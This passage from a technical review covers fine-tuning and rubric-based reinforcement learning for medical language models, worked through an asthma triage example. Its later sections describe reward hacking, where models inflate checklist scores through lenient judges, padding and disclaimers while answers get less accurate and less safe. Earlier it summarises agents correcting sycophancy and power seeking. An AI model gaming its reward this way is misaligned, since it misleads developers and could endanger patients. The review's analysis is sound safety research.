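Clinicians' personal style is a problem in these data. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found large differences in how much clinicians edit, including a group of 28 heavy editors who seem to have restructured whole drafts. Unless a developer limits how much each clinician contributes, a few people's habits could dominate the training data. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Some of those changes correct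 an overconfident draft, but others may reflect a cautious writing style or something the clinician saw in the room, so a model trained on all of them might simply hedge more.

When clinicians leave text unchanged, that is also weak evidence that the text is correct. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors in India who revised a model's answers to patients, a few admitted to skipping minor corrections when a draft seemed good enough. Some edits adapted the answers to local practice, such as by changing prices from dollars to rupees. Training on those edits would suit a model used in Indian clinics but not one used everywhere.

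### Does the improvement carry over to new questions?

In an early study, *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning on safe replies made three medical models comply less with unethical requests. The researchers collected 1,800 requests that violate the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as asking for help with a fake medical degree. They used GPT-4 to write safe replies to half of them, checked the replies by hand and fine-tuned the models on these 900 examples. They tested the models on the other 900 requests, using GPT-3.5 to rate compliance on a scale from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned models' performance on four sets of medical questions held up. Training on 900 examples of general safety also made the models safer on medical requests, but less so than training on the medical examples.

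This shows that a small number of examples can teach a model to refuse. But refusing is unusually easy to learn, since nearly the same reply is right every time, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect harmfulness score. The man with asthma made a legitimate request, and the model has to work out from his symptoms which answer is right.

Lyu and colleagues ran a pilot that fine-tuned a model on example answers before they developed the rubric-based training that is ClinAlign's main method. They randomly split HealthBench's 5,000 conversations into 3,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question, working from the question's rubric, a model's draft and a clinician's ideal answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, on these 9,000 examples for two passes through the data. Its score on the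 training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, mostly during the first pass. Its score on the test questions fluctuated without any sustained gain.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model memorised rubrics without learning to generalise. However, it scored 52% on questions it had trained on, which suggests that it memorised the rubrics only partly.

A later study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), got a very different result. It is mainly about ProRubric, a way of scoring rubrics, but uses fine-tuning as a baseline. Training ran for three epochs on 26,162 answers from a public collection, each the best of six samples according to a rubric. The HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1 for a 4-billion-weight model and from 31.4 to 40.4 for an 8-billion-weight model. The smaller model also rose from 54.1 to 66.3 on HealthBench Consensus, whose prompts were not in the training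 data.

Fine-tuning improved a model's answers to new questions in one study but not in the other. Different judges probably explain much of the gap in starting scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the main judge gave the untrained smaller model 26.6, while a second judge gave it 38.1. But a stricter judge doesn't by itself explain why only one model improved. A difference in the starting models could explain it, because a weaker model has more to gain from imitating good answers, and the two studies may not have started from the same version of Qwen3.

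The successful study also had nearly nine times as many distinct prompts as Lyu and colleagues' pilot, which had three answers to each question, and it made about four times as many training updates. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that adding distinct questions helped more than repeating a smaller set, even with the same amount of computation. The comparison between the two studies is imperfect, though, because the successful study's 26,162 prompts also covered science, writing and general dialogue.

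How the answers were written may matter as much. GPT-5.1 could see each question's rubric, so its answers probably include points that a reader could not infer from the question alone. This resembles the problem with ungrounded edits, where the model learns to produce details without learning when they are needed. The best of several samples may be easier to learn from, provided the samples were written without the rubric.

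The most likely explanations seem to be more varied questions and answers that were easier to learn, but neither study isolates their effects. A direct test would train the same model on each dataset separately and grade the results with the same judge. For now, Lyu and colleagues' pilot is good evidence that one way of fine-tuning on a few thousand questions can fail, but it only weakly supports the broader claim that fine-tuning can't generalise.

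The gains in the later study came with losses on other tests. The fine-tuned 4-billion-weight model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the larger one lost 1.2. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they lost 5.1 and 12.0 points respectively. HealthBench scores alone would not have revealed these losses. Since each model was trained on all four kinds of material together, the medical answers may not be responsible.

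### Comparing the two methods on clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on four types of clinical work, with triage split into two decisions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B v2, and then applied DPO to the best fine-tuned version of each. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. Each cell lists Llama3's result first, then Mistral's.

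| Task | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7% / 22% | 28% / 33% | 36% / 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11 / 3.93 | 4.21 / 3.98 | 4.34 / 4.08 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.52* | 0.74 / 0.66 |
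| Judging whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.85 |

*The paper's abstract gives 0.52 and its results section gives 0.58.

Fine-tuning alone was enough for recognising an infection, where the model applied a fixed rule about symptoms and white cells in the urine. DPO helped with exam questions and with choosing who should answer a message, which depend on less explicit criteria. Savage and colleagues suggest that seeing wrong answers helps a model learn more complex patterns. That is plausible, but the DPO models also had extra training, and no comparison group received the same amount of additional fine-tuning. The results on summaries are weaker evidence because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred examples and graded the output, so the models may partly have learned to write like GPT-4.

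Results were mixed on urgency, the task closest to the asthma case. DPO raised Llama3's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.91 but did not usefully improve Mistral's. One physician labelled all the messages, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones, which are often the hardest to triage. The F1 score also doesn't show whether the remaining errors were mostly under-triage or over-triage. DPO needed two to four times as much computing time as fine-tuning, which is still modest for models this small.

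### Automated researchers outside medicine

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a much larger set of experiments from general AI safety, in which AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and hallucination (here, making claims that a supplied source doesn't support). Close medical equivalents are replies that go along with a delusion and notes that contain invented facts.

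Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, run it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and receive scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model, and methods that significantly reduced general ability were rejected.

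For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The same could happen in the asthma case, where a model could learn to pick the right letter in a triage test and still give bad advice in a conversation. A clinical team would do better to train against several independently written tests of missed emergencies and reserve another for evaluation.

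The agents' choice of method depended on the failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals were to fine-tune the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% were to use preference training, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference training when it scored better. The agents' choices partly reflect what was popular in the research they had read, so the most common method for a failure may not be the best one.

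Chen and colleagues also found that larger training sets didn't produce better scores. In a separate trial, training on about 2,400 examples brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Dataset size is therefore a less convincing explanation for the conflicting HealthBench results, though variety may still matter.

None of the ten failures was medical, and the checks on general ability covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. A method could pass all three checks and still make a model worse at triage. The approach also depends on good benchmarks, which don't yet exist for many clinical failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive later training on other tasks, which a clinical team would need to know before relying on a fix through repeated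 model updates.

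## Training against clinicians' checklists

Unlike supervised fine-tuning and preference training, rubric-based reinforcement learning doesn't need answers written in advance. It needs only a patient's message and a rubric, because the model writes its own answers during training and an LLM judge scores them against the rubric.

### From a checklist to a reward

One round of training on the asthma message has five steps:

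1. The model writes several answers to the same message, often 8 or 16.
2. An LLM judge decides, criterion by criterion, whether each answer meets the rubric.
3. The training software adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total available. The result is the answer's reward.
4. The software compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

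Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the third step as a normalised weighted sum:

reward = Σ (w × c) ÷ Σ w

Here w is the number of points a criterion carries, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a clinician's rubric for the man with asthma has five criteria: send him to emergency care now (10 points), name the danger signs (3), ask about his inhaler use (3), advise on follow-up (2) and advise on triggers (2). An answer that only sends him to emergency care and names the danger signs scores (10 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.65.

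### Comparing answers within a group

Most of the medical studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the last two steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for training on mathematics problems. A common earlier method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that cost by using the average reward of the group:

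advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here is an invented group of four answers to the man with asthma. The last column adds a sixth criterion, explained below the table.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with sixth criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 999 now; danger signs | 13/20 = 0.65 | +1.22 | +1.16 |
| Call 999 now; nothing else | 10/20 = 0.50 | +0.17 | +0.75 |
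| See your doctor tomorrow; danger signs, inhaler question, triggers | 10/20 = 0.50 | +0.17 | −0.62 |
| See your doctor tomorrow; danger signs | 5/20 = 0.25 | −1.57 | −1.30 |

Both "see your doctor tomorrow" answers earn the two follow-up points, because a judge applying the criterion literally accepts any follow-up advice. The more detailed one ties with the answer that only says to call 999. These tied answers both score above the group's average of 0.475, so training makes both more likely, even though waiting until tomorrow could kill the patient.

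The clinician can prevent this by adding the item "does not advise him to wait", worth 10 points. Gunjal and colleagues word such pitfalls positively, so an answer earns points for avoiding the error. The detailed but dangerous answer now scores 10 out of 30, below the average, so training makes it less likely.

To update the model, GRPO maximises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the group:

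min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × divergence

The ratio is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clipped ratio is this ratio limited to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a good answer's tokens by more than 20% brings no further benefit, so one lucky answer can't change the model too much. The last term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model and, as in DPO, a higher β keeps it closer.

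Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update from the best asthma answer makes both "call 999" and a needless greeting more likely. Only comparing many answers separates the two. *CoCA* (2026) develops a method for assigning credit by criterion, but cautions that its results on medical questions are not evidence of clinical safety.

The method also needs variation among the answers in a group. If every answer tells the man to see his doctor tomorrow, the rewards differ only on minor criteria, and training favours the best-explained version of the wrong advice. A model that sends him to emergency care in 5% of its answers would do so at least once in about a third of groups of 8, and in just over half of groups of 16. Fine-tuning the model on the clinician's corrected answer first would make groups that include this advice more common.

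### Should one number stand for the whole rubric?

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, argue that adding the scores for all criteria into one reward lets a model make up for failures on hard criteria by doing well on easy ones. They instead train on one kind of criterion at a time, such as accuracy and then completeness. On held-out HealthBench conversations, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.716, compared with 0.690 when trained on the sum. Models of three other sizes gained between 0.011 and 0.026.

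They also found that the summed reward varied less between answers than the reward for any one kind of criterion, and they think this weakens the training signal. That explanation is doubtful for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so brings small differences to the same scale as large ones. A judge's mistakes can still obscure small differences more easily, but the compensation problem seems the better explanation.

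Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it give the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed sum. The judge can treat a missing referral as decisive, but a developer can no longer trace a low mark to a particular criterion.

### Who writes the rubric

Writing a rubric for every training question takes a lot of clinicians' time, so Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a model could do it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

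| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark as the reward | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics were about as useful as the physicians' when it had a good answer to work from, and less useful when it didn't. So clinicians' knowledge still matters, but they can supply it by writing an answer and let a model write the checklist. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses models to build consensus rubrics. Two medical experts, who didn't know which method had produced which rubrics, rated these as more clinically relevant than rubrics from a single generator.

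In another of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, and removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised it to 38.8%. A score averaged over 1,000 conversations barely changes when a model misses one emergency, so the pitfall result need not contradict the asthma example, where one pitfall decided whether a dangerous answer became more likely. Gunjal and colleagues also suspect that models write poor pitfalls, because a useful pitfall has to anticipate how the model in training will fail. A labelled failure, such as the "see your doctor tomorrow" reply the man received, could be used directly as a pitfall, but the experiment didn't include any.

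### ClinAlign: 111 physicians and 7,034 rubrics

Lyu and colleagues put much more physician time into their rubrics for ClinAlign. A group of 111 physicians worked on the 7,034 medical examples, and three of them labelled each pair of answers. GPT-5.1 used the majority's choice to draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which one physician reviewed and another audited.

A physician revising the asthma rubric might delete the question about inhaler use, because the patient has already said he took ten puffs, and might reword the follow-up criterion so that "see your doctor tomorrow" no longer meets it.

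The rubrics needed 1.34 rounds of revision on average, and three-quarters needed only one. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per example. If those hours cover the three labels as well as the reviews and audits, each physician spent about a minute on each task. That is very little time to compare two chatbot answers or check up to 20 criteria, so some errors probably got through.

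Lyu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight answers per question. The table shows the trained model's scores on HealthBench, the harder subset of HealthBench, and two parts of LLMEval-Med, a benchmark drawn from health records and expert-written scenarios.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | LLMEval-Med, reasoning |
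|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% | 39.2% |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% | 39.2% |
| Revised by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% | 46.1% |
| Generated from principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 80.7% | 42.2% |
| Generated from principles, more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 87.2% | 44.7% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics raised the model's score on HealthBench-Hard from 5.2% to 22.9%. None of the training questions came from HealthBench, so the improvement carried over to new questions, unlike the improvement in Lyu and colleagues' own fine-tuning pilot.

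However, training on the unrevised drafts accounted for 16.0 of those 17.7 points. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on the hard subset, which could be noise, and 4.1 points on HealthBench as a whole, which is more convincing. Lyu and colleagues write that the revisions made triage and escalation more consistent, but the model trained on the unrevised drafts scored higher on safety and ethics. Even the unrevised drafts relied on clinicians' judgment, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer the physicians preferred before it wrote them.

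Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning did not improve consistently, and they conclude that the training mainly improved the quality of answers. That is a concern for failures like the asthma case, where the model identified the danger signs but didn't draw the right conclusion from them.

### Condensing the rubrics into principles

A rubric written for one question doesn't apply to others, so Lyu and colleagues condensed theirs into 119 reusable principles. They worked with physicians to set up four ways of classifying a question: by its urgency, by what remains uncertain, by whether the user is a health professional, and by which of 21 tasks the user wants done. Software grouped similar rubric criteria within each category, GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, and physicians edited the results. Under one principle, for cases that might be urgent, a response should use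 non-alarmist language, list next steps in order, and include advice on when and where to seek care.

For each new question, GPT-5.1 chooses the categories, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into specific criteria. It produced rubrics for 16,872 further questions this way, without physicians writing any of them. Adding these questions raised the 4-billion-weight model's score on HealthBench-Hard to 27.2% and a 30-billion-weight model's from 15.0% to 33.4%. The larger model scored slightly above OpenAI's o3 (31.6%) and just behind Baichuan-M2, a specialised medical model (34.7%). All three still missed about two-thirds of the available points.

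The number of questions may not explain all the improvement. Lyu and colleagues stopped training when performance levelled off, typically within 20 updates. If each update covered 64 questions, a typical run used at most about 1,280. The added questions came from different sources, so their variety could have mattered more than their number. That would fit the separate experiment, in which distinct questions helped more than repetition.

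The method depends on classifying each question correctly. If GPT-5.1 classified the asthma message as non-urgent, the rubric might have no criterion for calling 999, and training would then reward a well-written reply that didn't tell him to call. A physician who read the question might catch the error, but the principles are meant to make that review unnecessary.

### Using the principles to revise an answer

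The principles can also improve an answer without training. The model classifies the question, retrieves the matching principles, writes criteria from them and revises its draft to meet those criteria. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on HealthBench-Hard, this raised the scores of several models. Most of the benefit came from the first few revisions.

A developer can apply this method to a finished model and update the principles whenever guidance changes, but answers are slower and more expensive. It works best for omissions. If a model recognises the man's asthma attack as an emergency but omits what to do while waiting for the ambulance, it can add that advice when it revises its answer. But the same model does the classifying, so if it doesn't recognise the emergency, it will probably retrieve the wrong principles and revise its answer to fit them.

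### Health-SCORE: 29 criteria for every question

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed about 5,000 HealthBench criteria into 29. The original criteria came from conversations about health data tasks, such as writing up a clinical note. Software grouped similar criteria, and the researchers refined the groups with expert review. Two experts checked a tenth of the group assignments and judged 95% of those correct.

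Some of the 29 criteria, such as not inventing clinical information, apply almost everywhere. Others, such as one that calls for combination therapy, would be harmful if applied to every patient. A language model therefore rates how relevant each criterion is to the question, and the system keeps only the most relevant, 11.5 on average. Qwen3-8B scored 34.5% on the health data tasks with this selection, compared with 5.1% when all 29 criteria applied to every question.

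The training reward weights all the selected criteria equally. An answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses one for each harmful one, and the software divides the total by the number of criteria. On the five asthma criteria, an answer that says "call 999 now" and lists the danger signs would score 2/5 = 0.40, while the detailed answer that leaves the man at home would score 4/5 = 0.80. Adding a criterion that deducts a point for harmful advice would change the scores to 0.33 and 0.50, so the dangerous answer would still score higher. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't capture differences in severity.

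Even so, the trained models did well on physicians' original rubrics, which include the weights. Qwen3-8B scored 34.5%, compared with 32.1% when a model wrote a rubric for each question and 27.8% with one generic instruction. The method's results were also close to those from training on physicians' rubrics for each conversation. During training, the selected criteria were in the models' instructions as well as in the reward, so some of the gain may come from telling the models what to do.

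In one example, a user asked for a short account of a child's ear infection to be turned into a clinical note. The original model added signs the user hadn't mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, which is a kind of failure clinicians often report. The trained model kept to the facts supplied. A single example can't establish how often this happens. Average answer length fell from 683 to 364 tokens, so the higher scores didn't come from longer answers.

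### Do general principles carry over better?

General principles are likely to carry over to new cases. A criterion such as "States when to seek emergency care" can recur in thousands of rubrics with different symptoms each time, so the model has to learn the behavior to score well. From "gives 150 mEq of bicarbonate over four hours", which resembles a criterion in Gunjal and colleagues' data, the model learns only about one patient. Lyu and colleagues add that principles collected from many similar questions cover points that someone writing a single rubric might forget.

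Their own comparison supports this only weakly. On the same 7,034 questions, the principles scored 1.5 points higher than the physicians' rubrics on HealthBench-Hard and 0.1 higher on HealthBench as a whole, but the rubrics did better on all five other measures. The stronger argument for principles is that they give similar results on new questions and take almost none of physicians' time.

Principles can also be too general. Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list of criteria, such as "response is concise", to every question and got worse results than with rubrics specific to each question. Yang and colleagues' 29 criteria also did badly when the system didn't select among them. General criteria seem to work when they are specific to medicine and the system selects the ones that suit the question.

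Even a well-chosen principle may leave out the most important detail. "See your doctor tomorrow" could satisfy a principle about stating when and where to seek care, but the correct threshold, no improvement after ten puffs of an inhaler, comes from asthma guidance. For dangerous failures with clear national guidance, it would make sense for clinicians to write specific criteria and use principles for the rest of the answer.

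### What the scores measure

Gunjal and colleagues report that training against checklists gave a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on an LLM judge's overall mark. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so part of the improvement may reflect how that model grades.

Lyu and colleagues chose their training judge, Qwen3-32B, by comparing its decisions with GPT-4.1's on 11,446 criteria. The two models agreed on 87.6% of them, compared with 76.4% for a judge with 4 billion weights. A mistake on the asthma rubric's 10-point criterion would change the reward by 0.5, more than the difference between the best and worst answers in the example. Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of consistent ones.

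There is some evidence that the stronger judges are reliable. Yang and colleagues cite HealthBench's own validation, in which GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes. They also had o3 grade the same GPT-5 answers, written with and without their criteria in the prompt. Adding the criteria raised the context awareness score from 0.23 to 0.50 under GPT-4.1 and from 0.22 to 0.49 under o3. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one judge, but OpenAI made both, so they may share biases.

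The tests also overlap with the material that inspired the training. Yang and colleagues condensed roughly 5,000 criteria into 29. Their full set of health data tasks has about that many, with 477 conversations and about ten criteria each, so the 29 probably draw on the rubrics of the held-out conversations too. Lyu and colleagues used their own questions, but urgency, uncertainty and the user's expertise are also HealthBench themes. CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different questions and its own safety criteria, provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues' method also did better on it than the generic and model-written rubrics.

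Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model only on medical questions, yet its score on a creative writing test, also marked by an LLM judge, rose from 13.2% to 61.3%. They believe the model had become better at following instructions and organising an answer. It may equally have learned what LLM judges tend to favour, in which case some of its medical gains would have the same cause.

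## When checklist scores rise and answers get worse

Reward hacking means that a model's measured reward rises without the improvement developers wanted the reward to measure. In rubric training, it has two causes. The LLM judge may give credit for something the answer doesn't contain, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. A better judge helps with the first cause but doesn't fix a rubric with missing criteria.

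### Credit for content that isn't there

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI compared a weak and a strong training judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice on 12,519 medical prompts with model-written rubrics, using rewards from GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the trained models' answers but had no influence on training. Because the training judge and the panel graded the same answers against the same rubrics, any gap between their scores comes from the judging.

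The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only new credits. A new credit is a criterion that the training judge accepts at one checkpoint but rejected at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier.

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose the asthma model starts earning the 10 points for emergency care and the 3 points for danger signs. If the panel finds the danger signs but all three members find no referral to emergency care, the rate is 10 ÷ 13 = 77%.

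In medicine, the rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge. Two runs on science questions showed the same contrast. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion weights gave a similar rise of about 25 percentage points, so using a larger model did not prevent the problem.

The rate is hard to interpret because an inconsistent judge will award some new credits wrongly even if the model hasn't changed. As real learning slows, these errors make up a larger share of new credits, so the rate rises. But random errors can't explain why the weak judge's score kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak judge also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

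Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The asthma examples here are invented:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion is "tells him to call 999 and explains why", and the judge accepts an answer that only explains the danger.
- **Implied content treated as stated (35%).** The answer lists the signs of a severe attack, and the judge infers that it must have sent him to hospital.
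- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The criterion requires an emergency call, and the judge accepts "get medical advice soon".

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. In the asthma case, any of the three types could result in the dangerous reply getting the 10 points meant for the safe one.

A controlled experiment makes the causal link clearer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature. Ordinary rubric training on HealthBench raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, and training with a bonus for phrases that offer a blessing raised it only to 43.2.

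### What the rubric leaves out

Even a strong judge didn't prevent the second kind of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model and the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when shown the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness improved from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Safety fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61.

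Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't foresee every way it might mislead. Training raised the share of "include" criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but a model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any answer, including one that should have told the man to call 999.

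Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the team didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation. No clinicians compared the answers, and the panel that did had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which favored shorter answers.

The overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench, compared with 1.02 on the model-written rubrics. Safety did not fall on HealthBench. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, and 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding something. Better-balanced rubrics could explain some of the difference, but the questions also differ.

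### Easy criteria can pay for a missed decision

A rubric can include the critical decision and still reward answers that get it wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this with two HealthBench scores. Rubric coverage is the usual score, based on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness is based on the HealthBench Consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. One criterion, for example, is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

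Training Qwen3-4B against a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal, Lyu and their colleagues reported are coverage scores, so they don't rule out a similar fall.

One test message reads "My baby has a fever." The trained model's answer is 10,890 characters long and fails both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

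This is the compensation problem that Lan and colleagues described. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else the answer gets right. Training can therefore raise the score quickly through points that fit any answer about asthma, such as advice on triggers, while answers still rarely include the referral.

The researchers could see this incentive before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower the reward, because the checklist had no criterion against it.

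DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, produced both scores. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, but it did worse on criteria about complex responses. Two other judges also scored appropriateness lower after training, though the size of the fall depended heavily on the judge. A model from the same family as the training judge scored it 78.0 before training and 69.8 after, while GPT-5.6-luna scored it 33.7 and 14.4. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than its size.

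### Requiring criteria to hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

group result = product of the results for its criteria (1 if met, 0 if not)

reward = Σ (group weight × group result) ÷ Σ group weight

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. A criterion that describes a fault counts as "met" when the answer avoids the fault.

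In the asthma rubric, a clinician could group the referral (10 points) with the danger signs (3 points) and leave the other three criteria separate:

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Call 999 now; danger signs | 13/20 = 0.65 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| All criteria except the referral | 10/20 = 0.50 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| Call 999 now; nothing else | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0/20 = 0 |

Grouping doubles the gap between the first two answers, from 0.15 to 0.30. It also weakens the incentive to list danger signs without acting on them. Under the summed score, listing the signs always adds 0.15. If the model makes the referral in only 5% of its answers, independently of whether it lists the signs, listing them adds an average of 0.65 × 0.05, or about 0.03, to the grouped score.

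The last row shows a serious drawback. A bare instruction to call 999 could save the man's life, yet it now scores below an answer that leaves him at home. This can happen in ProRubric's rubrics too. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, an answer that sends the patient to hospital still fails the emergency group if it omits advice not to eat or drink. Clinicians should therefore group a life-saving instruction only with equally necessary items, or keep it separate and give it a very high weight.

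ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that removes all of the group's credit. A clinician could put the inhaler question, follow-up advice and triggers in a second asthma group that fails if the answer tells the man to wait. "See your doctor tomorrow" would then get no credit from either group, whatever else the reply contained. Clinician-labelled failures would be a natural source for these clauses, but in the experiments a language model wrote them, and the automatic checks covered their structure but not their medical accuracy.

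The table shows how several versions of the reward affected the 4-billion-weight model:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
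| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that appropriateness had lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Giving each answer a single overall mark did about as well, in line with Gunjal and colleagues' results. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help, so a clinician can't rely on a larger weight to protect the referral.

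ProRubric's 36.8 is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers explain that group scores are still added together, so extra material in one group can make up for a failure in another. In their car accident rubric, the emergency group carries 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it but passes the other three groups still scores 174 ÷ 233, or about 0.75. They also argue that the untrained model's appropriateness came partly from cautious answers that missed most of the requirements. Covering more of the requirements improves an answer, but not enough to make up for burying an emergency referral.

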